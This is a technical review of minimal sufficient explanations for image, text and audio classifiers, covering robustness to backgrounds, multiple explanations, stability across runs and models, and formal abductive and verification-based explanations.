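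ConvAD also selects different pixels. The Dice score measures the overlap between two sets as twice the number of shared pixels divided by their combined size, so identical sets score 1. For ReX on ImageNet, explanations found with two different masking values had an average score of 0.50 to 0.65, depending on the network. The average between ConvAD's explanations and those found with a masking value was 0.23 to 0.48. Unequal sizes lower the score, but they don't explain the whole difference. For RegNetY at γ = 0.9, a typical explanation found with zero masking would score about 0.57 if it lay entirely inside ConvAD's explanation. RegNetY's average over all thresholds and masking values was 0.23.

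A fairer comparison would use explanations of the same size. One could take each masked explanation, add its next-ranked pixels until it was as large as ConvAD's, and paste both onto the same backgrounds. If ConvAD's explanations still did better, the gain would have to come from which pixels they included.

### The results on real photographs

When the backgrounds were images of other classes, ConvAD still did better than the masking values, but all the scores were lower. At γ = 0.9, the strictest threshold, ConvAD's explanations kept their label on only about 20% of backgrounds, even though they had at least 90% of the network's original confidence when ConvAD found them. On ImageNet, the ones found with ReX took up 16% to 27% of the picture.

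Plain backgrounds are easier because no class already has a high score that the explanation must overcome. As a rough example, suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives most of them a confidence of about 0.001 on a plain background and the top class 0.002. An explanation only has to double its class's score relative to the top class to match it. If the background is instead a photograph that the network labels "dog" with a confidence of 0.6, the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.4, or about 0.0004 each. The explanation then has to raise its class's score relative to "dog" by a factor of 1,500.

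A low β on photographs is also hard to interpret, because it partly reflects the network's resistance to distractions and no one knows what the score ought to be. We could get a reference point by pasting the whole ibex, cut out along its outline, onto the same backgrounds. A score of 20% for part of the picture would be impressive if the whole animal kept its label on only 30% of the backgrounds, but if it kept its label on 95%, the same score would show that the explanation was missing a lot of what the network needs.

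### Reduced questions and sparse pixels

Feng, Wallace and colleagues found strange minimal inputs well before the work on β-robustness, in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). They studied language models using input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word from an input until no more can be deleted without changing the model's output. One model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

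The experiments covered three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about an image (VQA), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). Crowd workers also received the original and reduced inputs, but only for cases that the model got right.

| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 81% | 32% |
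| VQA | 2.3 | 76% | 41% |
| SNLI (three classes) | 1.5 | 55–76% | 28–61% |

When the workers compared a reduced input with one missing the same number of randomly chosen words, they preferred each about half the time. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training does not teach a model to lower its confidence when the input stops making sense.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in images. They define overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures with ten classes, they kept the most important 5% of each image, about 51 pixels, and set the rest to zero. A ResNet18 classified these fragments with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the full images. Four people classifying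 such fragments were right 19.2% of the time, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network reached 90% confidence with only 9.1% of the image on average. These pixels were often near the border. In a photograph of a pizza, they followed the shape of the plate and the table behind it.

Carter and colleagues also found that minimal sets were smaller for wrongly classified CIFAR-10 images than for correctly classified ones, whereas Kelly and colleagues found the opposite on all 15 of their ImageNet networks. This may be partly because Carter's group required a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly's required only the top label. The disagreement is another reason not to treat the size of a minimal set as a sign of error.

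Recent work has extended both findings to larger models. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) deleted pieces of a prompt's worked examples as long as a language model's outputs for two test questions stayed the same. Across six models, they removed an average of 65% of the characters (range 38% to 87%). The models needed the labels and logical structure of the examples, but not most of the ordinary prose. What remained was less bizarre than "did", possibly because the prompt had to work for two questions and pass a repeat check, a stricter test than Feng's group used. But the models and the task were also different.

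Models that accept both text and images can often answer questions about an image correctly without seeing it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models released in 2025 questions about pictures without showing them the pictures. On six benchmarks, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. Guessing explains some of this, since a model that normally scores 60% on a four-option test would keep 42% of its accuracy by guessing at random. But *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that adding the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on which of ten subject areas was tested, and guessing alone would not produce such large differences. The paper argues that standard training lets models ignore the image, because a model that does so can score almost as well on the training objective as one that uses it.

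### Is the model brittle, or the test?

These results can be read in two ways. The network may rely on flimsy evidence, which minimal explanations expose. Or it may work properly on real inputs, and the test produces strange results because it uses inputs the network was never meant to handle. Experiments that change only the test or only the network can help distinguish these readings.

Changing the test without changing the classifier often reduces the problem. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed half the patches from ImageNet photographs using LayerMask instead of black or grey squares, and ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of the photographs correctly. ResNet-50's weights had not changed, so the squares had caused much of the confusion about mazes and crosswords. Jain and colleagues got a similar result with a vision transformer, which treats an image as a list of separate patches.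 They could delete patches without replacing them, and the transformer kept its original label even when large parts of the image were missing.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that a very simple correction can reduce the bias caused by masking. They trained a vision transformer to detect brain tumours, and it labelled one scan "tumour". When they masked irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They then left the network unchanged and replaced its output scores z with Wz + b, choosing the matrix W and the vector b so that the labels for masked images would match those for complete images as closely as possible. This was often as effective as retraining the network, which suggests to them that the bias is often superficial.

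Their measure of bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class frequencies on masked images and on complete ones. If a network labels half of all complete scans "healthy" but 90% of masked ones, the bias is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

This measure can miss individual errors. If masking turned every "tumour" into "healthy" and every "healthy" into "tumour", the frequencies would still be half and half, so the bias would be zero. A low value therefore does not show that any particular explanation is reliable. However, Sridhar and colleagues also report that LIME and SHAP identified important features more accurately after the correction.

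Changing how the network is trained can also help. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing, masking changed its predicted labels much less often. Feng and colleagues trained their models to be uncertain about reduced inputs. The average reduced SQuAD question then grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and one question that had been reduced to "did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?". Accuracy on complete questions barely changed (from 77.4% to 78.0%), so the odd behaviour on fragments was not necessary for this accuracy.

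The best evidence that a classifier really relies on flimsy cues would be that a new network can classify images from those cues alone. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the 5% fragments, and a ResNet18 reached 95.0% accuracy on fragments of the test images, compared with 51.3% on randomly chosen pixels. They conclude that the networks learned these cues because they are real statistical patterns in the data.

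That conclusion may be too strong. Every fragment, including those from the test images, consisted of pixels chosen to preserve the original network's label. The positions of those pixels could reveal the label to the new network even if their colours did not. Balasubramanian and Feizi showed that the outline of a mask can reveal the class of the object behind it. Randomly chosen pixels carry no such information, so the drop to 51.3% does not rule this out. Training a network on the positions alone would show how much of the accuracy comes from them.

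Asadi and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small language model on the text of questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On new questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. No other network had selected the words, so the clues must have been in the questions themselves. This shows that a model can score well on a dataset while ignoring most of the input, but it does not show that image classifiers do the same with pixels.

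The evidence fits a mixture of the two readings. Much of the strangeness in where minimal explanations lie seems to come from the test. In the ibex and platypus examples, the explanation moved onto the animal when Chanchal and colleagues changed how they hid the other pixels but kept the same network. That does not prove ConvAD right, since Carter and colleagues warn that an explanation can look sensible to a person and still misrepresent the network. But ConvAD's explanations also survived on more backgrounds, a result that doesn't depend on whether they look sensible to a person.

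Blank areas can't have caused the failures on real photographs, because those backgrounds have none. But a pasted image is still an unnatural collage, and in many cases the network may be right to name the other object. Until someone measures how often complete objects keep their classification when pasted in the same way, the 20% figure is best read as a limit on what these explanations guarantee, not a measure of how brittle the network is.

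How much odd behaviour on fragments matters depends on whether a system will ever receive them. A classifier that only processes complete photographs may never receive anything like a minimal explanation. But inputs do go missing in practice. Asadi and colleagues note that when an upload fails, a model may describe the missing image anyway. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose skin photographs that did not exist, melanoma was among its most common answers.

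## Would another run, a similar input or another model give the same explanation?

An explanation can change when someone reruns the tool, photographs the same object again or uses another network that gives the same label. The old explanation may no longer be true, or there may be more than one true explanation.

The five-feature classifier's input has five minimal explanations on a masked background: AB, AC, ADE, BCD and BCE. A tool could report AB on one run and AC on the next, and both reports would be true. A small change to the input can also make an explanation false if its score has no margin above the threshold, even when the change is too small to notice and barely affects the classification. If C drops from 1 to 0.99, the whole input still scores 14.97, but AC scores only 7.97, just below the threshold of 8, so AC is no longer sufficient. AB is unaffected.

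We can tell these cases apart by running the classifier once more, but not by comparing the two explanations alone. In the extra run, we keep the old explanation's features at their new values, mask everything else and check whether the class stays the same. Most studies of stability skip this step and measure only how much the explanations overlap.

### Several explanations for one output

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2024), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe MultEX, a program that extends ReX to look for several explanations of the same label:

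1. It computes ReX's responsibility map.
2. It places a circular "searchlight" at a random point, masks everything outside the circle and runs the network. If the original label does not appear, it enlarges the circle a few times. If that fails too, it moves the circle, favouring areas of high responsibility, and starts again from the original size.
3. Once the label appears, it applies ReX's final step to the pixels inside the circle, which removes most of the unnecessary ones.
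4. After several searches, it keeps the largest group of explanations in which no two overlap by more than the user allows.

The abstract of the 2024 version reports more than one explanation for 96% of the images in ImageNet-mini, a small subset of ImageNet. The tables in the version for the ECAI conference in 2025 give a lower figure. These are the shares for ResNet50 when explanations may not overlap at all:

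| Dataset | Images | More than one explanation | More than one, each keeping 90% of the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-mini | 3,923 | 92% | 48% |
| PASCAL VOC | 1,449 | 80% | 36% |
| ECSSD | 1,000 | 84% | 45% |

Nearly half of the images with several explanations therefore have them only if we accept sets with low confidence. Sets that must keep 90% of the confidence are also larger, so fewer of them fit in an image without overlapping. The true shares could be higher, because MultEX makes a limited number of searches and can miss explanations.

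An earlier program, SAG, searched for combinations of squares on a 7 by 7 grid. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) reports that SAG found an average of two explanations per image when they could not overlap, and five when they could share one square. Chockler and colleagues ran SAG on the same images as MultEX, and at the 90% threshold it found more than one explanation for 30% of the ImageNet images. A finer search evidently finds explanations that a fixed grid misses.

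The count also depends on what we treat as a different explanation. Chockler and colleagues cut a photograph of a dog into thin horizontal strips and make one explanation from the even strips and another from the odd ones. The two share no part of the dog but look the same to a person. If a difference of one pixel is enough to count explanations as different, their number can be enormous. The classifier with 100 equal features and a threshold of 10 has more than 17 trillion minimal explanations, one for every choice of ten features.

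Finding a second explanation can change what people conclude about a network. VGG19, an image classifier, labels one photograph "tennis racket", and MultEX found two separate explanations for that label. One is part of the racket and the other is the player's shorts. Someone who saw only the racket would miss the network's error of treating the shorts as evidence of a racket. If they saw only the shorts, they might think the network could not recognise rackets.

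### Which pixels produced the label?

Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, a study of audio classifiers, write that it is not usually possible to establish which pixels produced an image's label, because there are so many minimal sufficient sets. A reader who is shown only one sufficient set may think that those pixels produced the label.

The network computed the label from the whole picture, just as the small classifier computed its score of 15 from all five features. The explanation AB describes what would happen if C, D and E were masked, but they were not masked when the classifier produced its output. Masking any one feature leaves a score of at least 10, so no single feature was necessary, and none belongs to all five minimal explanations.

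The forest fire has the same structure, because either the lightning or the arsonist's match could have caused it. The lightning was enough to burn down the forest, but it does not follow that the lightning, and not the match, burned it down.

The set a tool reports depends on its ranking. ReX's preferred explanation of the bus photograph was around the rear tyre, but Chockler and colleagues extracted another from the same map. This one consisted mainly of the front tyre, with a very small piece of the rear tyre because the front tyre was apparently not enough by itself.

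When a picture has several explanations, a common test of explanation tools also becomes less reliable. In a deletion test, researchers remove pixels in order of importance and record the network's confidence. They usually take a fast drop as a sign of an accurate ranking, but if a picture contains several explanations, confidence should stay high until all of them are damaged. Chockler and colleagues found four separate explanations in a starfish photograph, which had a deletion score of 0.32, compared with 0.10 for a bison photograph with only one important area. The starfish's worse score reflects the picture and is little evidence of the ranking's quality.

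### Running the same tool again

Two runs of ReX can rank the pixels differently because each uses new random splits. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, measured how much this kind of randomness matters for sequences of events. They studied classifiers that predict how a process will end, using records that included hospital cases and traffic fines. An explanation works like a rule because they count a set of events as sufficient if every case in the data with those events gets the same prediction.

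AC4PM's developers compared their causal method with LIME by explaining 10 cases from each of 22 datasets 10 times, with a different random seed each time. They scored consistency on an index where 1 means that every run gave the same explanation. For a neural network, AC4PM scored between 0.70 and 1.00, with an average of 0.88, while LIME scored between 0.28 and 0.96, with an average of 0.67. LIME did worse on longer sequences, probably because it relies on a random sample of altered inputs, which covers a smaller share of the possible inputs as the number of features grows.

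The comparison with SHAP is less favourable to the causal method. SHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets. On the other 10, SHAP and AC4PM each had the higher score five times, and AC4PM was the most stable of the three methods only once. AC4PM's overall lead therefore comes mostly from datasets that SHAP could not process.

All these sets had to pass the same sufficiency test. When two runs produced different sets, both sets usually gave rules that held in the data, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 30% of the explanations were wrong.

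When a tool ranks features, two with nearly equal scores can swap places between runs. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran LIME, SHAP and DiCE 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets. They estimated the distribution of each feature's score and measured how much the distributions overlapped. They call a ranking k-stable if its top k features have clearly separate distributions.

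SHAP's scores were practically identical across runs on two of the datasets. DiCE was much less stable. On a dataset about customers leaving a company, with a random forest (which combines many decision trees) as the classifier, a baseline that assigned random scores was at least as stable as DiCE for 96% of the inputs.

Low k-stability can be harmless. Conti and colleagues show that k-stability falls when the features' true importances are close together, and if two features matter equally, either order is acceptable. High stability is not evidence of accuracy, since a program that always ranked the features alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

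### A slightly different input

Concern about small input changes goes back to work on attribution maps, which give every pixel a score. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues called a map fragile if the input could be altered so that it looked the same to a person and got the same prediction but had a substantially different map. They searched for such alterations deliberately, so their work shows that fragile maps exist but not how often ordinary changes to an input have this effect.

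Later researchers have tried less hostile changes. Conti and colleagues report that Pawlicki shuffled feature values, replaced them with the median or added random noise, and found that shuffling affected SHAP most, though the size of the effect varied between datasets. They also report that Agarwal and colleagues object to measuring stability this way, because two similar inputs may cause quite different activity inside a network even when the label is the same, and an accurate explanation should then change. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare the change in the explanation with changes in the network's internal activity or output scores, as well as in the input.

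Measures of this kind apply to scores and are less suitable for minimal sets. A smooth score can change gradually with the input, but a set is either sufficient or not, and minimality leaves many sets with such thin margins that a small change in the input can make them insufficient. In the example above, a 1% change in C made AC and BCE insufficient, both of which had a margin of 0, while the other three explanations remained sufficient. A user who needs an explanation that also covers nearly identical inputs could check several explanations on those inputs and keep the one that is sufficient most often.

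### The same network, trained again

Training a network involves random choices, such as its initial coefficients and the order in which it receives examples. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in choices like these. (The "Rashomon effect" is the existence of many different models with about the same accuracy.) On CIFAR-10, every group's average accuracy was between 85.7% and 86.8%, and individual networks were typically within half a percentage point of their group's average.

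Apicella and colleagues then compared attribution maps from pairs of networks that gave an input the same class, counting how many of the highest-scoring features appeared in both maps. On tabular data, the maps generally overlapped least when the networks had different initial coefficients. On images, which random choice varied mattered less. They warn that low overlap does not prove that two networks work differently, since the method that produces the maps could also cause it.

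*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds, in which 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order of importance. For the least stable pair, the order was close to a coin toss. When the test data also varied, the share of unstable pairs rose to 37%. The paper gives correlated features as a reason for the disagreement. If two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either without losing accuracy, so chance may decide which one it uses.

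Training runs can agree on broader conclusions even when they disagree on the details. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), which studies networks that plan delivery routes, found that two training runs agreed on the most important stop only about half the time. For one design, they agreed on the most important type of information 95% to 99% of the time, but this fell to about 63% for others. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) similarly found that a measure of shortcut use, calculated over many images, was stable across seeds, although individual attribution maps can vary.

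### Different networks, different pixels

Minimal sets differ more between networks of different designs. Kelly and colleagues, who ran ReX on 15 image networks, also compared the minimal sets from the best network of each design, using photographs that all of these networks classified correctly. The average Dice score, which measures overlap and is 1 for identical sets, was between 0.14 and 0.30.

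Differences in size explain some of this. A typical Inception set is about four times as large as one from EVA Giant, a large transformer, so even if the smaller set lay entirely inside the larger, their Dice score would be about 0.38. The actual score was 0.14. Size matters much less for EVA Giant and ConvNext, whose sets are both small. These two networks have almost the same accuracy, about 89%, but their average score was 0.29. For two sets of equal size, a score of 0.29 means that each set shares 29% of its pixels with the other.

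Kelly and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so every search began with the same partitions of the image. But they compared only one set per network, and most images have several. Two networks could both recognise a seashell from either its top or its base alone, while ReX returns the top for one and the base for the other. The overlap between two ReX runs on the same network with different seeds would be a useful baseline.

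High overlap between minimal sets can also mislead. A ConvNext network labelled one photograph "television" and an EVA network labelled it "home theater", yet their minimal sets were very similar in size and position. The only way to tell whether the second network would give the same label on the first one's set is to run it on that set.

### Trying an explanation on another model

Kelly and Chockler tested whether explanations carry over between audio models. They used 13 models: five classify music by genre, five classify voices by emotion, and three classify speech as real or deepfake. Their tool, FreqReX, splits a recording into frequencies, removes some of them and converts the rest back into sound. It looks for a minimal set of frequencies that keeps the label and at least half of the original confidence (γ = 0.5). They then ran the other models for the same task on the resulting audio.

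A signal s with label c is *transferable* if every other model f̂ meets two conditions:

f̂(s) = c and H(f̂(s)) ≤ ε log₂ n.

Here n is the number of labels and H is the entropy of the model's confidence scores, which measures how evenly they are spread. Entropy is 0 when one label has all the confidence and log₂ n when all labels have equal confidence. The user sets how much uncertainty to allow by choosing ε between 0 and 1, where ε = 1 allows any amount. Suppose a genre model gives "blues" a score of 0.19 and each of the other nine genres 0.09. "Blues" is the top label, but the entropy is 3.27 out of a maximum of 3.32, so the result would fail for any ε below about 0.98. Kelly and Chockler use entropy because some model designs routinely report much higher confidence than others, so comparing the scores directly would be misleading.

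Few signals will satisfy every model, so they also define *partial transferability*. Its two scores are again called α and β, but they are now shares of the other models instead of contexts. α is the share that give the same label, and β is the share that meet the entropy condition. Different models may meet each condition, so with four other models, α and β could both be 0.5 even though no model gives the same label with low entropy.

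The main results are α scores. The averages below cover every pair of models, and the last column shows how often a second model would match the first if it chose labels at random:

| Task | Sufficient signals | Complete signals | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music genre (10 labels) | 26% | 42% | 10% |
| Emotion (7 labels) | 18% | 27% | 14% |
| Deepfakes, ASVspoof2019 (2 labels) | 55% | 76% | 50% |
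| Deepfakes, In The Wild (2 labels) | 48% | 51% | 50% |

Complete signals, which are also necessary for the label, generally transferred better. The difference was not statistically significant for emotion, but for genre the gain was 16 percentage points. Sufficient signals may therefore transfer poorly in part because they are minimal, since evidence that is just enough for one model can be too little for another.

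### Models that disagree with the rest

Kelly and Chockler call a model a "flat-earther" if it rejects the other models' signals and they reject its signals. None of the 13 models fits this description completely.

The closest is an emotion model, VC5, whose signals kept their label on other models only 11% of the time. But VC5 gave the same label to 79% of the signals from another model, VC2, while VC2 gave the same label to under 2% of VC5's signals. For deepfakes on ASVspoof2019, SP3's sufficient signals transferred only 30% of the time. Its complete signals, which contain more of the recording, transferred 76% of the time, so most of its isolation disappeared.

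Signals from SP1, another deepfake model, transferred better than any others on ASVspoof2019, at over 80%, but SP1 gave the same label to only 19% of SP2's signals and 35% of SP3's. Both figures are well below the 50% expected from random choice, which suggests that SP1 tends to give fragments the opposite label. A further experiment supports this. Kelly and Chockler averaged many sufficient signals with the same label into one recording. They could combine almost all of SP1's "real" signals without losing the label, but only 47% of its "fake" ones, while the pattern was reversed for SP3.

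### Does poor transfer reveal a shortcut?

Kelly and Chockler compare audio models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious signals from its questioner. If several horses could really do arithmetic, they argue, the same information should work for all of them. They conclude that models relying on real musical cues would have a transfer rate much higher than 26%, and suggest that the higher rates for deepfakes may reflect genuine information.

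The last suggestion is weak, because the deepfake averages are close to what random choice would give with two labels. The argument about music has a different problem, because a recording can contain several valid cues, such as the characteristic rhythm, harmony and instrumentation of blues. Suppose a recording contains four good cues and each model can use two of them, picked at random and independently of the other models. A cue that is enough for one model would then be enough for another only half the time, though neither uses a shortcut. Kelly and Chockler tested one sufficient signal per recording and model, and acknowledge that the rates would probably change if they tested several.

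*Does Explainable Machine Learning Uncover the Black Box in Vision Applications?* (2021) gives a similar example from images, a zebra that one network recognised from its legs and another from its legs and face. The legs and face are both parts of the zebra, so the difference is no reason to suspect either network.

Good transfer between models does not rule out shortcuts, because models trained on the same data could learn the same ones. The three deepfake models were all trained on ASVspoof2019, and SP2's signals transferred to SP3 88% of the time on that dataset but only 54% of the time on In The Wild. Kelly and Chockler see this difference as a sign of overfitting. If they are right, some of the agreement came from details of the shared training data.

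Kelly and Chockler got more direct evidence by adding the combined "fake" signal to complete recordings of real speech from ASVspoof2019. This changed the label to "fake" 53% of the time for SP3 and 50% for SP2, but never for SP1. SP2 and SP3 therefore respond to a general pattern that can override the evidence in a real recording. SP1 was also the outlier in the transfer tests, though its label may have stayed the same here partly because it tends to label things "real".

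Kelly and Chockler write that SP1 uses "different, though still valid, frequencies". Its accuracy is 93%, against 99% for the other two, so its cues work on the test data, but this doesn't show whether they would work on new kinds of deepfake. Poor transfer is a reason to examine a model more closely. To establish that the model uses a shortcut, researchers must identify the cue, change it in complete recordings and show that the label changes with the cue even when the correct answer stays the same.

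## What does it cost to make an explanation robust?

An explanation that has to work on more backgrounds usually needs more features and takes longer to find. The classifier with 100 equal features shows how quickly the size can grow. Each feature has a weight of 1 and a value of +1, and the class needs a score of at least 10. The number of features an explanation must keep depends on what happens to the others:

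| What happens to the other features | Features to keep |
|---|---|
| Each falls by up to 0.5 | 0 |
| We mask them all | 10 |
| Each is +1 or −1 at random, and the class must hold 95% of the time | 24 |
| Each is +1 or −1 at random, and the class must hold 99% of the time | 29 |
| We mask them all, and half the original score must remain | 50 |
| Each takes any value from −1 to +1 | 55 |

The random settings assume that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that the features are independent. We can find the numbers in this example by arithmetic. But for a neural network, each requirement needs a separate search method, and some of these searches are far harder than others.

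### Explanations that hold for every value

The strictest requirement is the abductive explanation, a minimal set of features that guarantees the class whatever values the others take. For a classifier f and an input v with class c, a set S gives this guarantee if

for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c.

Kelly and Chockler prove that abductive explanations are equivalent to causal explanations over all contexts, which follows directly from the definitions. Each context is one setting of all the features, and the causal test changes the features in S to their values in v. Doing this in every possible context produces exactly the inputs that agree with v on S. The two definitions therefore test the same inputs, and both require minimality.

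In the five-feature classifier, the abductive explanations are ABC and ABDE, the two sets that worked in every context. We can confirm this by finding the contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose values we could change to get a different class. Changing a feature from +1 to −1 lowers the score by twice its weight. The original score is 15 and the threshold is 8, so the class flips if the changed weights add up to 4 or more. The minimal sets that reach 4 are A, B, CD and CE.

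An abductive explanation must share at least one feature with each of these contrastive sets, because otherwise all the features in one of them could change while the explanation's features stayed fixed. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the general result that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive set. Here, every abductive explanation must include A and B, plus either C or both D and E.

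For a larger classifier, even checking the guarantee is co-NP-complete. Cooper and Amgoud's *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* cites earlier proofs that a program can find one abductive explanation with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula can be true. The program can start with all the features and try to delete them one at a time. This works here because a set that guarantees the class still does so when we add a feature, though it can fail on a masked background. In the five-feature example, trying the deletions from A to E leaves ABDE, and trying them from E to A leaves ABC.

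Kelly and Chockler state that recognising an abductive explanation is co-NP-complete even when the test includes minimality, but their proof seems to have a gap. They treat a smaller sufficient set as a quick proof that the original set was not minimal. Checking that the smaller set is sufficient is quick for a short list of contexts but not for all possible contexts.

An abductive explanation must guarantee the output for every combination of values of the features it leaves out, including combinations that never occur. In an example adapted from Cooper and Amgoud, a classifier outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant, so it outputs 0 for a man who is not pregnant. The abductive explanation of that 0 needs both facts, because "he is a man" alone would also cover a pregnant man, who would get a 1. If we exclude pregnant men as impossible, "he is a man" is enough. Every ordinary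 abductive explanation contains one that works on the possible inputs, so excluding impossible inputs can make explanations smaller.

Counting only possible cases can also create misleading explanations. Suppose another classifier checks only whether someone is pregnant. "He is a man" now guarantees the output "not pregnant", although the classifier ignores gender. Cooper and Amgoud therefore discard an explanation if another one covers all the same possible cases and more. "Not pregnant" covers all men and many women, so it replaces "he is a man". This makes the search harder still, so they also propose versions that check only a sample of inputs. These need much less computation, but their explanations may contradict one another. For example, if nobody in the sample has both a high income and a recent default, "high income" could count as sufficient for a loan and "recent default" as sufficient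 for a refusal. Nobody can list which arrangements of pixels are possible photographs, so tests on images have to use either all arrangements or a sample.

A less demanding requirement is that the explanation should guarantee the class however much of the rest of the original input is revealed. *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (Li, 2026) studies this for decisions where the facts arrive one at a time. In Li's example, a lender approves a loan because the applicant has a stable income and low debt, withdraws the approval when a recent default comes to light, and restores it when someone verifies a guarantor. Stable income and low debt are therefore not a robust explanation of the final approval. Adding the guarantor makes the explanation robust, because the default can no longer change the decision.

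Li proves that checking such a set for an approved application is co-NP-complete, and that deciding whether one of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder. These results hold even if the auditor already has a complete list of the conditions that turn approval on and off. Small cases are still manageable. For decision trees on credit, income and medical data with 6 to 12 yes-or-no fields, exhaustive search could find the smallest robust sets, which had two to four fields.

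### Explanations that hold for small changes

The problem becomes easier for neural networks if the features outside the explanation can change only slightly. A distance-restricted explanation guarantees the class as long as none of those features moves by more than ε from its original value. Engineers already use verification programs to check whether any small change to a network's input could flip its class, and the same programs can test these explanations.

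The explanations depend heavily on ε, as the five-feature classifier shows:

| Largest change allowed (ε) | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | The empty set |
| 0.5 | Any single feature |
| 1 | AB, AC, ADE, BCD, BCE |
| 2 | ABC, ABDE |

At ε = 2 the features can fall to −1, and we get the abductive explanations. At ε = 1 the worst value is 0, which is also the masking value, so we get the explanations for a masked background. At ε = 0.4 no combination of changes can flip the class, so no feature has to stay fixed. The explanation for a small ε therefore contains the features that must stay fixed to keep small changes from flipping the class. Those features may be far from enough to produce the class if the rest of the input is missing.

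Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, present a program that finds such explanations. An earlier program, VERIX+, uses an exact solver, which either finds a change that flips the class or proves that there isn't one. Exact solvers are too slow for large networks, so FAME calculates bounds instead. For each rival class i, it finds a linear formula that is always at least as large as the rival's lead over the original class c:

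fᵢ(x′) − f_c(x′) ≤ Wᵢ · x′ + wᵢ, for every x′ in the allowed range.

If the right-hand side never exceeds zero for any rival class, the classifier keeps its original class. But the bound may be too loose to prove this even when it is true. FAME's explanations are therefore valid, but they may include features that could have been dropped.

FAME tries to "free" many features at once, meaning that it drops them from the explanation and lets them vary. It can't test them separately, because features that are safe to free alone can flip the class together. With ε = 2 in the five-feature example, changing C alone leaves a score of 9 and changing D alone leaves 11, but changing both leaves 5, which flips the class. The linear bound avoids this mistake by adding up the most that each freed feature can reduce the original class's lead. Features can be freed together as long as this total stays within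 the lead. In the example the lead is 7, and features A to E can reduce it by up to 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Starting with the smallest reductions frees E and D, for a total of 6, and leaves ABC as the explanation.

Each rival class has its own budget. Finding the largest set of features that fits all the budgets is NP-hard, so FAME chooses one feature at a time, always taking the one whose largest share of any budget is smallest. It then calculates tighter bounds by limiting how many more features can change at once, and repeats the process. Finally, it tests the remaining features one by one. The result may still not be minimal, so users can pass it to VERIX+ for an exact check.

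Boumazouza and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) with ε = 0.05 and traffic signs (GTSRB) with ε = 0.01. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation, with the time per explanation in brackets:

| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 (14 s) | 225 (9 s) | 224 (14 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 (57 s) | 122 (6 s) | 114 (34 s) |
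| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 (56 s) | 333 (5 s) | 333 (9 s) |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 (185 s) | 322 (7 s) | 322 (138 s) |

The FAME paper describes its explanations as consistently smaller, but they are larger on the fully connected GTSRB network. The result for that network is also odd because a single round of FAME left 243 features in the explanation, and further rounds should only reduce that number, yet the average after them was 333.

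An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so these explanations include 15% to 36% of the image, although they account for only slight changes in brightness. The networks are also tiny by current standards. The fully connected MNIST network has two hidden layers of ten units each.

On ResNet-2B, a somewhat larger network for 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's first round freed only 5 or 6 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed an average of 476 and took 32 minutes per picture on a data-centre processor. The final figure for the whole process is lower, at 241, although the last step should only free more pixels. The explanations therefore contain 53% or 76% of the picture, depending on which figure is right, and guarantee the class only for changes of less than 1% of the brightness range. Boumazouza and colleagues attribute much of the excess size to loose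 bounds. ReX's explanations are far smaller and take only seconds to find, but their guarantee covers only one background.

### Explanations that hold most of the time

A probabilistic sufficient explanation allows some failures. If z is a random input, S must satisfy

Pr(f(z) = c | z_S = v_S) ≥ β.

The classifier must give the original class in at least a share β of the cases where the features in S have their original values. For the classifier with 100 features, allowing a different class in up to 1% of these cases reduces the explanation from 55 features to 29.

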